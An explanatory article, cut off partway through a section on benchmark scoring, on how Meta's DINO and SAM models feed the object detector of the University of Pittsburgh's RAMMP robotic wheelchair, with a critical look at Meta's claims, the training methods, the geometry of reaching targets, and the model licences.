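# Meta's vision models in the University of Pittsburgh's robotic wheelchair project

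## The wheelchair project and what Meta announced

The Robotic Assistive Mobility and Manipulation Platform (RAMMP) is a powered wheelchair that climbs curbs and carries a robotic arm. The University of Pittsburgh leads the team developing it, and a US federal health agency funds the work. Software uses images from the chair's cameras to pick out cups, door buttons and curbs, and part of that software comes from Meta. Meta's blog post *Reimagining Independence* (27 July 2026) describes how the Pittsburgh team uses the company's models and how wheelchair users could benefit.

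According to Meta, the wheelchair's builders are the Human Engineering Research Laboratories (HERL), an institute of the University of Pittsburgh and the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and Assistive Technology Development (ATDev), a young company that grew out of the University of California, Berkeley. They use two families of Meta models that anyone can download. DINO, which Meta trained on images without human labels, converts an image into numbers that other software can use. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) traces the outline of any object a person or program indicates. The current detector uses the older DINOv2, and DINOv3 and SAM 3.1 are to be added later.

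Meta says a person could name or touch the cup they want instead of working through a complicated interface, and that this directly reduces the mental effort of picking it up. It also says the machine should react quickly with or without a network connection, because the computing happens on the chair. The later claims are broader. Meta promises "safer and more confident mobility", and Mansoor Khan, who manages the programme at the funding agency, credits the models with "increasing independence".

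These claims need different kinds of evidence. Anyone with a set of test photographs can check whether software finds a cup. Whether the arm then brings the cup to someone's mouth also depends on motors, control software and safety limits. Only trials with disabled people can show whether they need less help over an ordinary week.

### HERL and the federal award

Rory Cooper, a professor of rehabilitation engineering, founded HERL in 1994 and still directs it. He uses a wheelchair because of a spinal cord injury, and many of his staff of about 70 also have disabilities, according to Pittsburgh Magazine's *University of Pittsburgh Kicks Off Project to Imagine a Better Wheelchair*. He leads RAMMP with Jorge Candiotti, a biomedical engineer at HERL who also teaches physical medicine and rehabilitation at the university. Their laboratory had already built the Mobility Enhancement Robotic Wheelchair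 (MEBot), which repositions its six wheels to climb an 8-inch curb while keeping the seat level.

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, funds the project. According to the University of Pittsburgh School of Medicine's *University of Pittsburgh to Lead Team on Up to $41.5M Project*, officials announced the award of up to $41.5 million over five years on 4 November 2025, and the project had started that September. ATOS's *The open operating system for a robot with a person in it*, the website for the project's software, describes four phases with monthly reviews and quarterly milestone gates, which suggests that the full sum depends on progress. It also gives a contractual target of technology readiness level 8 to 9 on a nine-step scale. Level 9 means a system proven in ordinary use, so the target is much closer to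 a product than to a laboratory demonstration.

In *RAMMP*, its statement of aims, the funder ARPA-H promises greater independence through semi-autonomous operation and less reliance on caretakers. It also promises an open-source operating system for assistive devices and a digital twin, a simulated copy of the chair on which engineers can test designs before building them.

The project has made an operating system a priority because, according to its developers, nearly every power wheelchair sold in the Western world runs on closed software from two suppliers, R-net and LYNX, and outsiders cannot add a sensor or an arm without permission. A vision model is of little use if the wheelchair's controller will not accept its output.

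Cooper says his team is redesigning everything, from the seat to the operating system. Troy is more measured in *Pitt lab launches $42M project to merge latest in wheelchair, robotic arm*, a report for the local outlet TribLive, writing that stabilised chairs and robotic arms already exist in part, some of them thanks to HERL, and that the innovation is joining them into a single system. Cooper said much the same at the press conference, where he claimed that nobody had yet integrated robotic mobility with robotic manipulation. He plans an educational or research version first and a commercial one afterwards.

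Most earlier projects have failed at the second step. The ATOS developers say that ten of the 132 robotic wheelchairs built in research laboratories reached the market, but they give no source for these figures. Rosemarie Cooper, HERL's associate director of stakeholder engagement, told Pittsburgh Magazine that many of the laboratory's inventions still have no manufacturer.

### Who supplies what

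Kinova, a Canadian robotics company, is responsible for the arm. Kinova (2025) announced that it would develop a new generation of its Jaco arm with sensors at the gripper and help design the interface for controlling it. LUCI, which makes sensor systems for power wheelchairs, handles the cameras in RAMMP, according to Northeastern University's *This AI-powered autonomous wheelchair will deliver a new level of independence* (2025). LUCI's original product combined stereo camera, infrared, ultrasonic and radar data into one picture of the surroundings, according to Watanabe's *Getting to Know LUCI* (2020) in the trade magazine Mobility Management.

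ATDev has the broadest engineering role of the companies. ATDev (2025) described itself as a subcontractor that leads the design of the operating system and simulation platform and builds key hardware. Its co-founder Owen Kent has muscular dystrophy and has used a power wheelchair all his life.

The universities divide the research among them:

- Carnegie Mellon's researchers integrate the arm's software into the wheelchair.
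- Cornell's EmPRISE Lab works on robots that assist people, and RAMMP's *Publications and Press* page lists its grant as one for a "robotic mealtime system".
- Northeastern works on navigation, indoors and on the street, where a parked car across the pavement can leave today's autonomous systems stuck.
- Purdue looks at how the platform can fit into transportation systems, as Purdue University's *Purdue joins $41.5 million ARPA-H project to advance robotic assistive mobility* explains.

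Meta appears in none of the partner lists that the university and the companies published in November 2025. One of the lists names NVIDIA, the AI chip maker, as an "affiliated partner" alongside Amazon Web Services. NVIDIA launched a programme with Pittsburgh's two big research universities in October 2024. HERL's wheelchair was the first project the programme supported, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Assistive Technology Gets a Boost from NVIDIA Partnership*. NVIDIA has contributed staff time and computing power, helped create the digital twin, and provided processors that sit inside the chair.

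Meta's models help only with perception, the step that turns camera images into a list of objects and their positions. Other organisations make the arm, base, sensors, processors and the software that plans the robot's actions from that list.

### Milk from the refrigerator

At the November press conference, Cooper used two everyday tasks to explain the project's purpose. *HERL Awarded $41.5M Grant to Develop RAMMP System of Robotics, Wheelchairs* (Watanabe, 2025) gives the fullest account of his remarks. With present equipment, he said, getting milk out of the refrigerator may take 45 minutes to an hour, and a single sip of coffee 10 to 15 minutes. He wants the sip to take a few seconds and the refrigerator to open "as naturally as possible".

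Shorter accounts combine the two tasks. New Mobility's *This Wheelchair User Was Just Awarded $41.5 Million* gives the 10 to 15 minutes as the time for opening the refrigerator for a drink. Procyk, in *Pitt Researchers at HERL Awarded Up to $41.5M to Revolutionize Mobility*, also starts with the refrigerator but keeps Cooper's words "one sip". Since Pittsburgh Magazine and the ATOS developers both give the longer time for the milk, the shorter time is most likely for the coffee. These are an expert's estimates. None of the reporters mentions a timed study or says which arm and which users Cooper had in mind.

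He added that most people in this position ask somebody else to fetch the milk, though they would rather do it themselves. A helper does the job in well under a minute, so cutting the arm's time from 45 minutes to 20 would probably change very little. The arm has to become quick enough that people prefer using it to asking for help.

Fetching a drink is one of what clinicians call activities of daily living, which are routine tasks such as eating, drinking, dressing and opening doors. A common measure of independence is how many of these tasks a person can do without help. RAMMP aims to help with only some of them. Todd Roberts, ATDev's chief executive, told Northeastern University that robots are still far from helping people to dress or get out of bed. A person who needs a carer to get up every morning would therefore still need one. Once someone is in the chair, however, Roberts sees no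 reason why an arm and a vision system could not help with feeding, doors, medication and grocery shopping.

A robotic arm is not every wheelchair user's first priority. In 16 comments under New Mobility's article, readers asked for lower seats, proper suspension, better ground clearance and controls they could program themselves. None asked for a robotic arm. The commenters aren't a representative sample of wheelchair users, and some may have enough use of their hands to manage without an arm, but their requests show that much of the work of improving wheelchairs has nothing to do with computer vision.

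### The terms, by way of the same task

A wheelchair-mounted arm is a motorised arm that attaches to the chair and ends in a gripper. Engineers describe such an arm by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways it can move, usually one for each joint. Moving the gripper to any point within reach takes three, and turning it to any angle takes three more. RAMMP's arm has seven, according to *The next generation of wheelchairs can navigate curbs and hold beverages* (2026), an article on Pittwire, the university's news site. The extra one lets the elbow move clear of an obstacle, such as the refrigerator door, while the gripper holds the carton steady.

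This flexibility makes the arm harder to control. An ordinary joystick moves forwards and backwards and from side to side, so it can command only two movements at a time. To steer a seven-jointed arm with one, the user has to keep switching which movements the stick controls while judging distances by eye. Cooper did not break down his 45-minute figure, but switching probably accounts for some of it, and that is the part vision software could reduce. If the system can locate the carton, the user only has to choose it, and the system can calculate how to reach it. In this arrangement, usually called shared autonomy, the person chooses and corrects while the robot carries out part of the task.

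To locate the carton, the software must use object detection, segmentation, or both. Object detection finds known kinds of things in an image and draws a box around each, with a label such as "cup" or "door button". Segmentation marks exactly which pixels belong to an object, producing a mask. A box is enough to decide whether there is a cup on the table, but it is a poor guide for a gripper closing on the handle of a mug, because it also includes the gap inside the handle and whatever is behind it. A mask leaves those out. Neither gives the distance to the mug by itself, so the machine also needs depth measurements from its sensors.

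Detection and segmentation both start from a backbone, the part of a vision model that turns the raw image into features. These are long lists of numbers that encode edges, textures, shapes and, in a good backbone, roughly what kind of thing is where. Later parts of the model work only from the features. Meta says its backbone, DINO, suits a wheelchair because the chair can save power by computing the features once and sharing them among several small modules, such as one for detecting objects and another for tracking movement.

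Power matters because all of this has to run on an edge device, a computer on the machine itself rather than a remote server. A server can hold a far larger model, but a chair that depends on one loses its vision whenever the connection drops, for instance in a lift. The chair's own computer is limited by battery capacity, space and the heat it produces.

Much of Cooper's task would remain even if the vision were perfect. A refrigerator door resists being pulled and swings through the space where the wheelchair stands, so the arm has to grip the handle while the chair backs away at a matching speed. Cooper calls this coordination of base and arm the new part of the project, and Meta's models do not provide it.

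### What kind of document the post is

In the post, Meta describes its own products in use. Meta published it under the heading "Open Source" and ended it with links to more about DINO and SAM. It quotes Khan; Alicia Jackson, the director of ARPA-H; and Sivashankar Sivakanthan, chief of staff to the RAMMP project. All three work for the project or its funder and speak warmly of the models or of Meta. Meta quotes no independent researcher and nobody who describes using the chair.

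The lack of results is more important. Meta calls the models "fast and dependable" on compact hardware, but doesn't report what share of cups or curbs they correctly found, how many images they process per second, how many people have tried the system, or how many tasks those people completed. It also doesn't compare the chair with the same chair running other vision software, so readers can't attribute any gain to DINO or SAM in particular. The post opens with national figures on wheelchair users and injuries, which show the need for the chair but not how well it meets that need. Sivakanthan says that, beyond benchmark accuracy, what matters is whether a system works reliably in everyday life. That is a sensible standard, but the post contains no evidence of either.

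Meta is franker in the announcement's more technical passages, where it describes the detection of door buttons, cups and curbs as ready for real-world testing. Results from such testing are therefore still to come, even though the team had shown a prototype in April. Meta's list of remaining work includes robustness across varied conditions and temporal consistency, which means that the software should not lose a cup in one video frame and find it again in the next. The publications page on RAMMP's website has no results either. It lists press coverage and earlier research by the partners, and has a notice that the project's own publications are "coming soon".

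Meta's relationship with the project is also looser than Jackson's word "partnering" might suggest. The post describes a team using models that anyone can download, and it mentions no payment by Meta. But there is some direct contact. Wessling and Demaitre (2026), in *ATDev gives update on its journey building autonomous wheelchairs*, reported in August for the trade publication The Robot Report that ATDev was working with Meta to apply Meta's models to its chairs. They saw a particular use for models that can quickly segment a home that is new to the chair. Roberts told them that both Meta and RAMMP had bet on open source, so each side has a reason to want the other's work to look good.

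According to the same article, ATDev was in the early research and development stage. Its founders had no exact date for a chair that US regulators would oversee and insurers would pay for, but they expected to have such a chair within five years.

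## How the vision system is designed

The wheelchair recognises objects with RF-DETR, a fast detector that the computer-vision company Roboflow developed with Carnegie Mellon University. According to Meta, the Pittsburgh team uses SAM to outline objects in training images, turns the outlines into labels and trains RF-DETR on them, with DINOv2 as the detector's backbone. Once trained, RF-DETR finds cups and door buttons without SAM.

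Meta names these components but says little about how the team combined them. The papers that introduced the models explain how each one works.

### From photographs to labels

To train a detector, engineers need images in which every object already has a box around it and a name. The point of view also matters, because a camera on the wheelchair is lower than one held by a standing photographer, and a camera on the gripper may be a few centimetres from the mug. The training images therefore have to cover the angles, heights, backgrounds and lighting that the chair will meet, as Meta explains, though Meta doesn't say how many images the team used or where it took them.

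Outlining objects by hand is slow. In *Segment Anything*, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) report that professional annotators, who outlined objects by clicking on them with SAM's help, took 34 seconds per object at first and 14 seconds once the model had improved. At 14 seconds each, outlining 10,000 objects takes about 39 hours. In auto-labelling, a model does most of this work.

SAM has three parts. The image encoder, a large network, converts the image into a grid of features. The prompt encoder converts a prompt, such as a click, a box or a rough mask, into numbers of the same kind. The mask decoder, which is small, combines the two and calculates the probability that each pixel belongs to the object. Nearly all the computing happens in the image encoder, which runs only once per image. Each prompt then takes about 50 milliseconds in a web browser, so an annotator can click on ten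 objects in a photograph with little waiting.

A click is often ambiguous. Someone who clicks on the middle of an automatic door button might mean the wheelchair symbol printed on it, the button, or the button together with its mounting plate. SAM therefore produces three masks for such a click, which is usually enough to cover a whole object, a part and a part of that part. With a single output, the network would have averaged the possible answers into a mask that fitted none of them. SAM also estimates each mask's overlap with the correct one, defined as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. During training, Mintun and colleagues corrected the network only for the best of its three masks.

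Meta's researchers then used SAM to produce its own training data. For each of 11 million photographs, software prompted the model with a grid of 32 by 32 points, kept the stable masks with high confidence scores, and removed duplicates. This yielded 1.1 billion masks, about 100 per image. The masks have no labels, because even the human annotators in the earlier stages had not recorded what they were outlining. SAM can therefore outline a door button, but its output does not identify the object as a door button.

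The Pittsburgh team must therefore get the objects' names from another source. A person can click on an object and type its name. A separate detector can also draw a labeled box around the object, and SAM then refines the box into a mask. Mintun and colleagues suggest this use, with cats as their example. The newest version, SAM 3, accepts a name as the prompt. Meta doesn't say which method the team chose or which version of SAM it used.

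Software turns a named mask into a label for a detector by finding the mask's leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest pixels and drawing a rectangle through them. If the mask of a button spans columns 430 to 510 and rows 200 to 280 of an image, the label consists of those four numbers and the words "door button".

### What SAM 2 and SAM 3 add

Video is an easy way to collect varied images. If someone films a door while rolling towards it, each frame shows its button from a new distance and angle. The original SAM processes each image separately, so it would need a new prompt for every frame. In *SAM 2*, Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues (2024) added a memory so that one prompt can serve for a whole video.

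When a frame arrives, SAM 2's image encoder computes its features, and a component called memory attention adjusts them using information stored from earlier frames. The mask decoder then outlines the object. A memory encoder compresses the new mask and the frame's features and adds them to a memory bank for use on the next frame. The bank holds a limited number of recent frames and drops the oldest as new ones come in. It stores prompted frames in a separate queue, so the original click on the button remains available as a reference. SAM 2 also estimates whether the object is in the frame, which the original SAM could not do. Without that estimate, the model would have to outline something even while a passer-by was blocking the button.

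Annotators took 37.8 seconds per frame when they used the original SAM to outline an object from scratch in every frame, but only 7.4 seconds when an early version of SAM 2 carried their masks forward and they just made corrections. Meta says that "multi-view strategies" make RAMMP's detector consistent from different viewpoints, but doesn't explain what they are. Labels carried through a video would suit that purpose.

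Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) built SAM 3 to find every object that matches a short noun phrase, so the prompt "cup" produces a separate mask for each cup on the table. It can also take an example, such as a box around one cup, and find others like it. Its backbone is Meta's Perception Encoder, which handles both images and text. A detector proposes objects in each frame, and a tracker modelled on SAM 2 follows them through the video.

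One addition in SAM 3 addresses a common error, in which a detector finds a plausible match for something that isn't there. The model separately calculates the probability that the named thing appears anywhere in the image and the probability that a particular candidate is a match, then multiplies the two. Suppose the prompt is "door button" and the image contains only a round light switch. The switch might score 0.9 as a candidate, but if the probability that the image contains a door button is 0.1, its final score is 0.09.

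The phrases have to be short. Meta (2026) explains in *SAM 3.1*, its announcement of the latest version, that the model handles "a hardcover book" but needs a language model to break down "the second to last book from the right on the top shelf" first. A wheelchair user could probably ask for the red cup, but asking for the cup behind the kettle would probably require the language model.

To build SAM 3's training data, Meta had one model propose noun phrases for an image and another draw the masks. Human annotators, and later language models trained on those annotators' decisions, then checked whether each mask was good and whether the masks covered every object that matched the phrase. People corrected the images that failed the second check. The second check matters for RF-DETR too, because training treats everything without a label as background. If SAM misses a cup, RF-DETR is trained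 to ignore that cup. Meta calls RAMMP's automatic labels high-quality, but it describes no such check.

### How DINO learns without labels

RF-DETR's backbone starts with DINOv2's weights, the numbers Meta adjusted by training the model on 142 million unlabeled images. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) introduced the underlying method in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. They trained a student network and a teacher network with the same structure to give matching outputs for different views of the same image.

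Each round of training begins with software cutting several crops from an image. Two are large, typically covering more than half of it, and the others are small. The software also changes their colours and blurs some of them. The teacher processes only the large crops, and the student processes all of them. Each network produces $K$ scores for a crop, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If $z_i$ is the student's $i$-th score for crop $x$, then

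$$P_s(x)_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau_s)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(z_k/\tau_s)}$$

The temperature $\tau_s$ controls how sharply the probabilities concentrate on the highest scores. The teacher's probabilities $P_t$ follow the same formula with a separate temperature. Nobody names the $K$ categories or decides in advance what they should represent.

The difference between the two outputs is the cross-entropy:

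$$H(P_t, P_s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} P_{t,i}\,\log P_{s,i}$$

It is small when the student gives high probability to the categories that the teacher favours. Take three categories and a teacher output of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. A student output of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 gives a cross-entropy of 0.62, while 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 gives 1.54. Training adjusts the student's weights $\theta_s$ to reduce the total over all pairs of different crops:

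$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_s) = \sum_{a \in G}\;\sum_{b \in V,\; b \neq a} H\big(P_t(a),\,P_s(b)\big)$$

Here $G$ contains the two large crops and $V$ contains all the crops, large and small. The teacher processes only large crops, so when the student is given a picture of a mug's handle, its output has to roughly match the teacher's output for the whole mug. The student can do this only if its features capture what kind of object the handle belongs to.

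The teacher learns nothing directly from the images. After each step, its weights $\theta_t$ move slightly towards the student's:

$$\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\,\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_s$$

The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's past weights. The value of $\lambda$ starts at 0.996 and rises to 1, so at first the teacher's weights move 0.4% of the way toward the student's at each step. Caron and colleagues found that the teacher performed better than the current student throughout training, which is why it can serve as a target. Training failed when they instead copied the student's latest weights into the teacher.

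The two networks could agree perfectly without learning anything by giving the same output for every image. Two adjustments to the teacher together prevent this. Centring subtracts a running average from the teacher's scores so that no single category can dominate. Centring alone would push the output towards equal probabilities for all categories, so the teacher also uses a low temperature, which has the opposite effect.

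The network's internal maps followed the boundaries of objects, which surprised its makers because nobody had shown it an outline. For a robot, finding these boundaries is more useful than correctly guessing the subject of a photograph.

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, strengthened this local detail. The network, a vision transformer, divides an image into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each, along with one summary for the whole image. The original loss used only the summary. DINOv2's training adds a second loss, for which software hides some patches from the student but not from the teacher. The student must then match the teacher's output for the hidden patches:

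$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}} = -\sum_{i} p_{t,i}\,\log p_{s,i}$$

where $i$ runs over the hidden patches. To predict a hidden piece of a door frame, the student has to use the pieces around it.

The choice of images also mattered. The researchers started with 1.2 billion different images from the web, removed near-duplicates, and selected those that resembled images in well-organised collections. They trained a network with 1.1 billion weights, then kept it fixed while they trained smaller networks to match its output. These smaller networks make DINOv2 practical for a detector on a wheelchair.

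### Gram anchoring in DINOv3

Meta scaled the method up in *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), training a network with 6.7 billion weights on a collection that included 1.7 billion images selected from public Instagram posts. The network kept getting better at classifying whole images, but after about 200,000 training steps it got worse at segmentation and eventually fell below its early level. The features of each patch were growing more like the summary of the whole image, and unrelated patches began to look alike. In a picture of a door, the features on the button might no longer differ clearly from those on the wall.

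The remedy, Gram anchoring, uses an earlier version of the network as a reference for which patches should resemble each other. Suppose an image has $P$ patches, each with a list of $d$ numbers scaled to length 1. Stacking the lists gives a matrix $\mathbf{X}$ with $P$ rows and $d$ columns. The product $\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}^{\top}$, called the Gram matrix, then holds the similarity of every patch to every other, with 1 for features that point in the same direction and 0 for features that have nothing in common. The new loss measures how far the student's similarities have drifted from those of the earlier network:

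$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \left\lVert \mathbf{X}_S\mathbf{X}_S^{\top} - \mathbf{X}_G\mathbf{X}_G^{\top} \right\rVert_F^2$$

$\mathbf{X}_S$ holds the student's features, and $\mathbf{X}_G$ holds those of the earlier network, called the Gram teacher. The double bars with the subscript $F$ mean squaring every entry of the difference and adding up the squares.

The loss restricts only the similarities between patches. If training rotates all the features in the same way, the Gram matrix and the loss don't change. The network can therefore keep improving its features as long as two patches of the same button remain similar to each other and different from the wall.

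Siméoni and colleagues switched the loss on after a million steps, when the damage was already severe, and segmentation improved greatly within another 10,000. Using the model from step 100,000 or step 200,000 as the reference, or Gram teacher, gave similar results, but using the one from step 1,000,000 gave worse results, presumably because its own patch features had already degraded. As with DINOv2, the team then trained smaller networks to reproduce the large one's output.

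The degradation appeared in long training runs of models with more than about 300 million weights. Gram anchoring therefore let Meta train a much better large teacher model, and a small DINOv3 model on a wheelchair would benefit indirectly by learning from that teacher.

### Training RF-DETR

A backbone cannot detect objects by itself. In *RF-DETR*, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) took an existing detector called LW-DETR, replaced its backbone with DINOv2 and simplified its training. They compared four backbones in otherwise similar detectors, and DINOv2 was the most accurate, scoring two points of average precision higher than the one it replaced. They also report that DINOv2 helps a good deal when the training set is small, as it is likely to be for a project that collects its own pictures of door buttons.

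The detector belongs to the DETR family, named after the first detector to use a transformer. It relies on a set of object queries, typically 300 lists of numbers learned during training. A part of the network called the decoder uses each query and the backbone's features from across the image to propose one box, with a score for each kind of object. The software discards most proposals because their scores are low.

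During training, an algorithm pairs each labelled object with the one proposal that fits it best. The model learns to improve that proposal's box and label, and to mark the remaining proposals as containing no object. As a result, the detector tends to propose one box per object. Many older detectors propose several overlapping boxes for the same object and need a time-consuming extra step to delete the duplicates.

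RF-DETR also comes with a way to fit the network to the computer it will run on. Usually, engineers who want a faster version must design and train a smaller network. Robinson and colleagues instead change the network at random at every training step, varying five settings:

- the size of the image
- the size of the patches
- the number of decoder layers
- the number of queries
- the number of windows into which some layers divide the image, so that each patch exchanges information only with patches nearby.

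All the versions share one set of weights, so a single training run prepares thousands of them. The engineers then test the versions on images they set aside and choose the most accurate one that is fast enough. The chair's developers could switch to a different processor and pick another version without repeating the training. A larger image helps with small objects, such as a distant button, but takes longer to process. The search shows how much each time saving would reduce accuracy.

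Augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images, is another way to get more from a small collection. Meta says RAMMP does this but doesn't name the alterations. Robinson and colleagues used only horizontal flips and random crops. They warn against vertical flips in safety-critical uses because a detector trained on upside-down people may mistake a reflection in a puddle for a person. A wheelchair using such a detector could stop for a reflection on a wet pavement.

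RF-DETR finds only the kinds of objects it was trained to detect. If a user wants the chair to find a pill organiser and the model wasn't trained on them, the team must collect images, label them and train it again. SAM speeds up only the labelling.

Training RF-DETR also changes the DINOv2 weights it starts from, so the resulting features may no longer suit a module for depth or tracking. Siméoni and colleagues argue that sharing features saves power when the backbone is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed while engineers add small modules on top. Meta's power-saving argument is therefore stronger for the DINOv3 design the company describes than for the detector it says the chair uses.

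### From a door button to a point the arm can reach

The detector outputs a box in an image, measured in pixels, but the arm needs a position in metres. Meta's post doesn't describe how RAMMP measures depth or converts pixels to metres, so the following calculation illustrates the conversion using the standard camera model and invented numbers.

Suppose the detector draws a box around the door button from the labelling example, spanning columns 430 to 510 and rows 200 to 280. The centre of the box is at column 470 and row 240. The image is 640 pixels wide and 480 high, and the camera's line of sight passes through its centre, at column 320 and row 240. The button is therefore level with the line of sight and 150 pixels to its right. A depth sensor measures the distance to the button along that line as 0.8 metres.

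The sideways distance in metres is

$$X = \frac{(u-c)\,Z}{f}$$

where $u$ is the column of the target, $c$ the column of the image centre, $Z$ the depth, and $f$ the focal length of the camera in pixels. With $f = 600$,

$$X = \frac{150 \times 0.8}{600} = 0.2 \text{ metres}$$

The same formula with rows in place of columns gives a vertical distance of zero. The button is 20 centimetres to the right of the camera and 80 centimetres ahead.

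The software then has to convert the point into coordinates measured from the arm's base, using the camera's position and angle relative to the base. If the camera sits 30 centimetres to the left of the base and faces the same way, a button 20 centimetres to the right of the camera is 10 centimetres to the left of the base. The planning software can use that position to work out how to move the arm's joints.

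In this example, if the detector places the centre of the box 10 pixels too far to one side, the target moves by $10 \times 0.8/600$ metres, or 1.3 centimetres. The box is 80 pixels wide, which at this distance corresponds to a button about 11 centimetres across, so the gripper would still hit it. The same error could make the gripper miss the handle of a mug. At twice the distance, a 10-pixel error would move the target by 2.7 centimetres.

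Depth errors are worse. If the sensor reads 0.85 metres instead of 0.8, the sideways position changes by only 1.25 centimetres, but the gripper aims for a point 5 centimetres inside the wall. A camera mounted one degree out of line shifts the target by about 1.4 centimetres, as much as the detector's 10-pixel error. A better vision model wouldn't correct either problem. To press a button safely, the arm therefore also needs to sense contact and stop.

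### What runs on the chair now

Meta's post is unclear about which models the system uses now. It describes RAMMP's perception system as using RF-DETR with DINOv2, trained on labels from SAM, and it ends by listing DINOv3 and SAM 3.1 among the models that the team will integrate in future. But an earlier section, headed "Running DINOv3 and SAM on Edge Devices", describes engineers compressing both models for small, battery-powered computers. It also quotes Sivakanthan, RAMMP's chief of staff, as saying that running "models like DINOv3 and SAM on-device" enables real-time perception.

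The post's description of RF-DETR is a more reliable guide to the design than its passage about edge devices. The description specifies what each model does, while the passage is mostly about engineers and robotics in general. The team may already be trying DINOv3 and SAM on the chair's computer alongside the main detector, or may only plan to. Either way, the post gives no good reason to credit the current prototype with the benefits of Gram anchoring or SAM 3's text prompts.

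The planned models would add capabilities that the current system lacks. RF-DETR processes each image with no record of the previous one, so it does not provide the temporal consistency that Meta lists as remaining work. SAM 3.1 keeps a memory of earlier images, and it would also let users name objects that are not on a fixed list. According to Meta, its main improvement over SAM 3 is that it can follow up to 16 objects in one pass through the network, whereas SAM 3 needed a separate pass for each. Meta timed this on a data-centre processor, which is far more powerful than anything a wheelchair battery could run for long.

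Meta also says the current system has "360-degree environmental awareness". This requires enough cameras to cover every direction, because RF-DETR can find objects only in the images it receives.

### Two models called DINO

Meta says the team uses "tools built off of DINO" to query the robot's cameras for door buttons, cups, and curbs or ground, but it doesn't name the tools. It also doesn't say whether a query is typed, spoken, or chosen from a short list, although the engineers are now working on voice and touch input.

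Plain DINOv2 cannot take text. Meta trained it on images alone, so it has no link between the word "cup" and the visual features of a cup. With a detector such as RF-DETR on top, a program can pick out the boxes labelled "cup", but only because someone put that word on the detector's list of labels. Letting users choose any word requires additional training.

*DINOv2 Meets Text* (Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for that training, called dino.txt. The method leaves DINOv2's weights unchanged, adds two small trainable layers on top, and trains a new text encoder on pairs of images and captions. Training moves each image's features closer to those of its own caption and further from those of other captions. Software can then compare the features of the word "cup" with those of every patch in an image, and the most similar patches show roughly where a cup is. *dinov3.seg*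 (2026) notes that DINOv3 also has a text-aligned version.

Grounding DINO, another well-known tool that accepts text, isn't built on Meta's DINO. It is a detector that takes an image and a phrase and draws boxes around whatever matches the phrase (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). It is named after a different DINO, a detector presented by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), whose name comes from "DETR with Improved DeNoising Anchor Boxes". Zhang and colleagues trained their detector on labelled boxes, whereas Meta trains its DINO without labels. Grounding DINO uses Swin as its backbone for images and BERT for text. Its developers worked at Tsinghua University, the International Digital Economy Academy, Microsoft Research and other institutions, but not at Meta.

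It is unclear from Meta's wording whether the team's tool extends Meta's DINO backbone or works independently of it. A successful query is evidence about the backbone only if the tool extends it. The team could clear this up by naming the software.

### Licences

Meta describes the vision models RAMMP uses as open source. The term usually means that anyone may use, change and redistribute software for any purpose. The models in the current detector fit that definition better than the ones due to replace them.

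| Model | Licence | Does "open source" fit? |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| SAM and SAM 2 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| DINOv3 | DINOv3 License | No, because it forbids some uses |
| SAM 3 | SAM License | No, for the same reason |
| RF-DETR, Nano to Large | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| RF-DETR, XL and 2XL | Platform Model License 1.0 | Probably not, because Roboflow sets its own terms |

The Apache 2.0 licence permits almost any use, including in commercial products whose own code stays secret. Roboflow applies it to all of RF-DETR's code and to the four smaller models. To use the two largest, users must first accept Roboflow's own licence, according to its *RF-DETR+ Extension Package*. Meta doesn't say which size the chair uses. The chair's computer runs on battery power, so one of the smaller models is more likely, and in that case the whole detector is open source.

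The terms for the newer models are stricter. Meta's *DINOv3License* (2025) allows people to use, modify and redistribute the model for free and does not ban commercial use. But it prohibits military, nuclear and espionage uses, as well as work on guns or illegal weapons. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must keep the same terms and display the words "Built with DINOv3". Meta's *SAM License* (2025) for SAM 3 has nearly the same conditions but no display requirement. *SAM License 2025-11-19*, an entry in the licence catalogue ScanCode LicenseDB (2025), classifies it as "Proprietary Free", meaning that the software costs nothing but its owner restricts how people may use it. To download SAM 3.1, people must also agree to share their contact details, according to Meta's download page, *SAM 3.1*.

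The banned uses have little to do with wheelchairs, so the restrictions would probably not stop RAMMP from adopting the new models. But they would complicate the open-source operating system that ARPA-H has promised. If the developers included DINOv3, they would have to pass on Meta's conditions for that component and could not offer the whole package under a licence like Apache 2.0. Meta can also change the DINOv3 terms with immediate effect, as long as the new version is "similar in spirit". A company that expects to support a wheelchair for many years might reasonably prefer to stay with DINOv2.

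## Accuracy in benchmark tests

Researchers compare detectors by running them on shared collections of photographs in which people have drawn boxes around the objects and labeled them. The usual score, average precision (AP), runs from 0 to 100, but an AP of 55 doesn't mean that a detector finds 55% of cups. The RF-DETR, DINOv3 and SAM 3 papers all report AP, and some of their tests come close to isolating what Meta's models contribute.

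### How average precision works

The scoring software calculates the overlap between each of the detector's boxes and the box that a person drew. As with SAM's masks, this is the shared area divided by the total area that the two cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that don't touch to 1 for identical boxes. A detector's box counts as correct if its label is right and its overlap exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it found. Proposing more boxes usually raises recall and lowers precision, so AP combines the two.

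Suppose the test photographs contain four cups and the detector proposes four boxes. The first, second and fourth boxes, ranked by confidence, are correct, but the third contains a bowl. Precision is 1 at the first and second cups. At the third cup, three of the four proposals are correct, so precision is 0.75. The detector misses the last cup, which counts as 0. The average of 1, 1, 0.75 and 0 is 0.69, or an AP of 69.

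The software repeats this for every kind of object and for ten overlap thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. It then averages the results. The higher thresholds reward boxes that fit tightly, and they are much harder to meet for small objects. If a box has the right size but sits $d$ pixels too far to one side, and it is $w$ pixels wide, then

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{w-d}{w+d}$$

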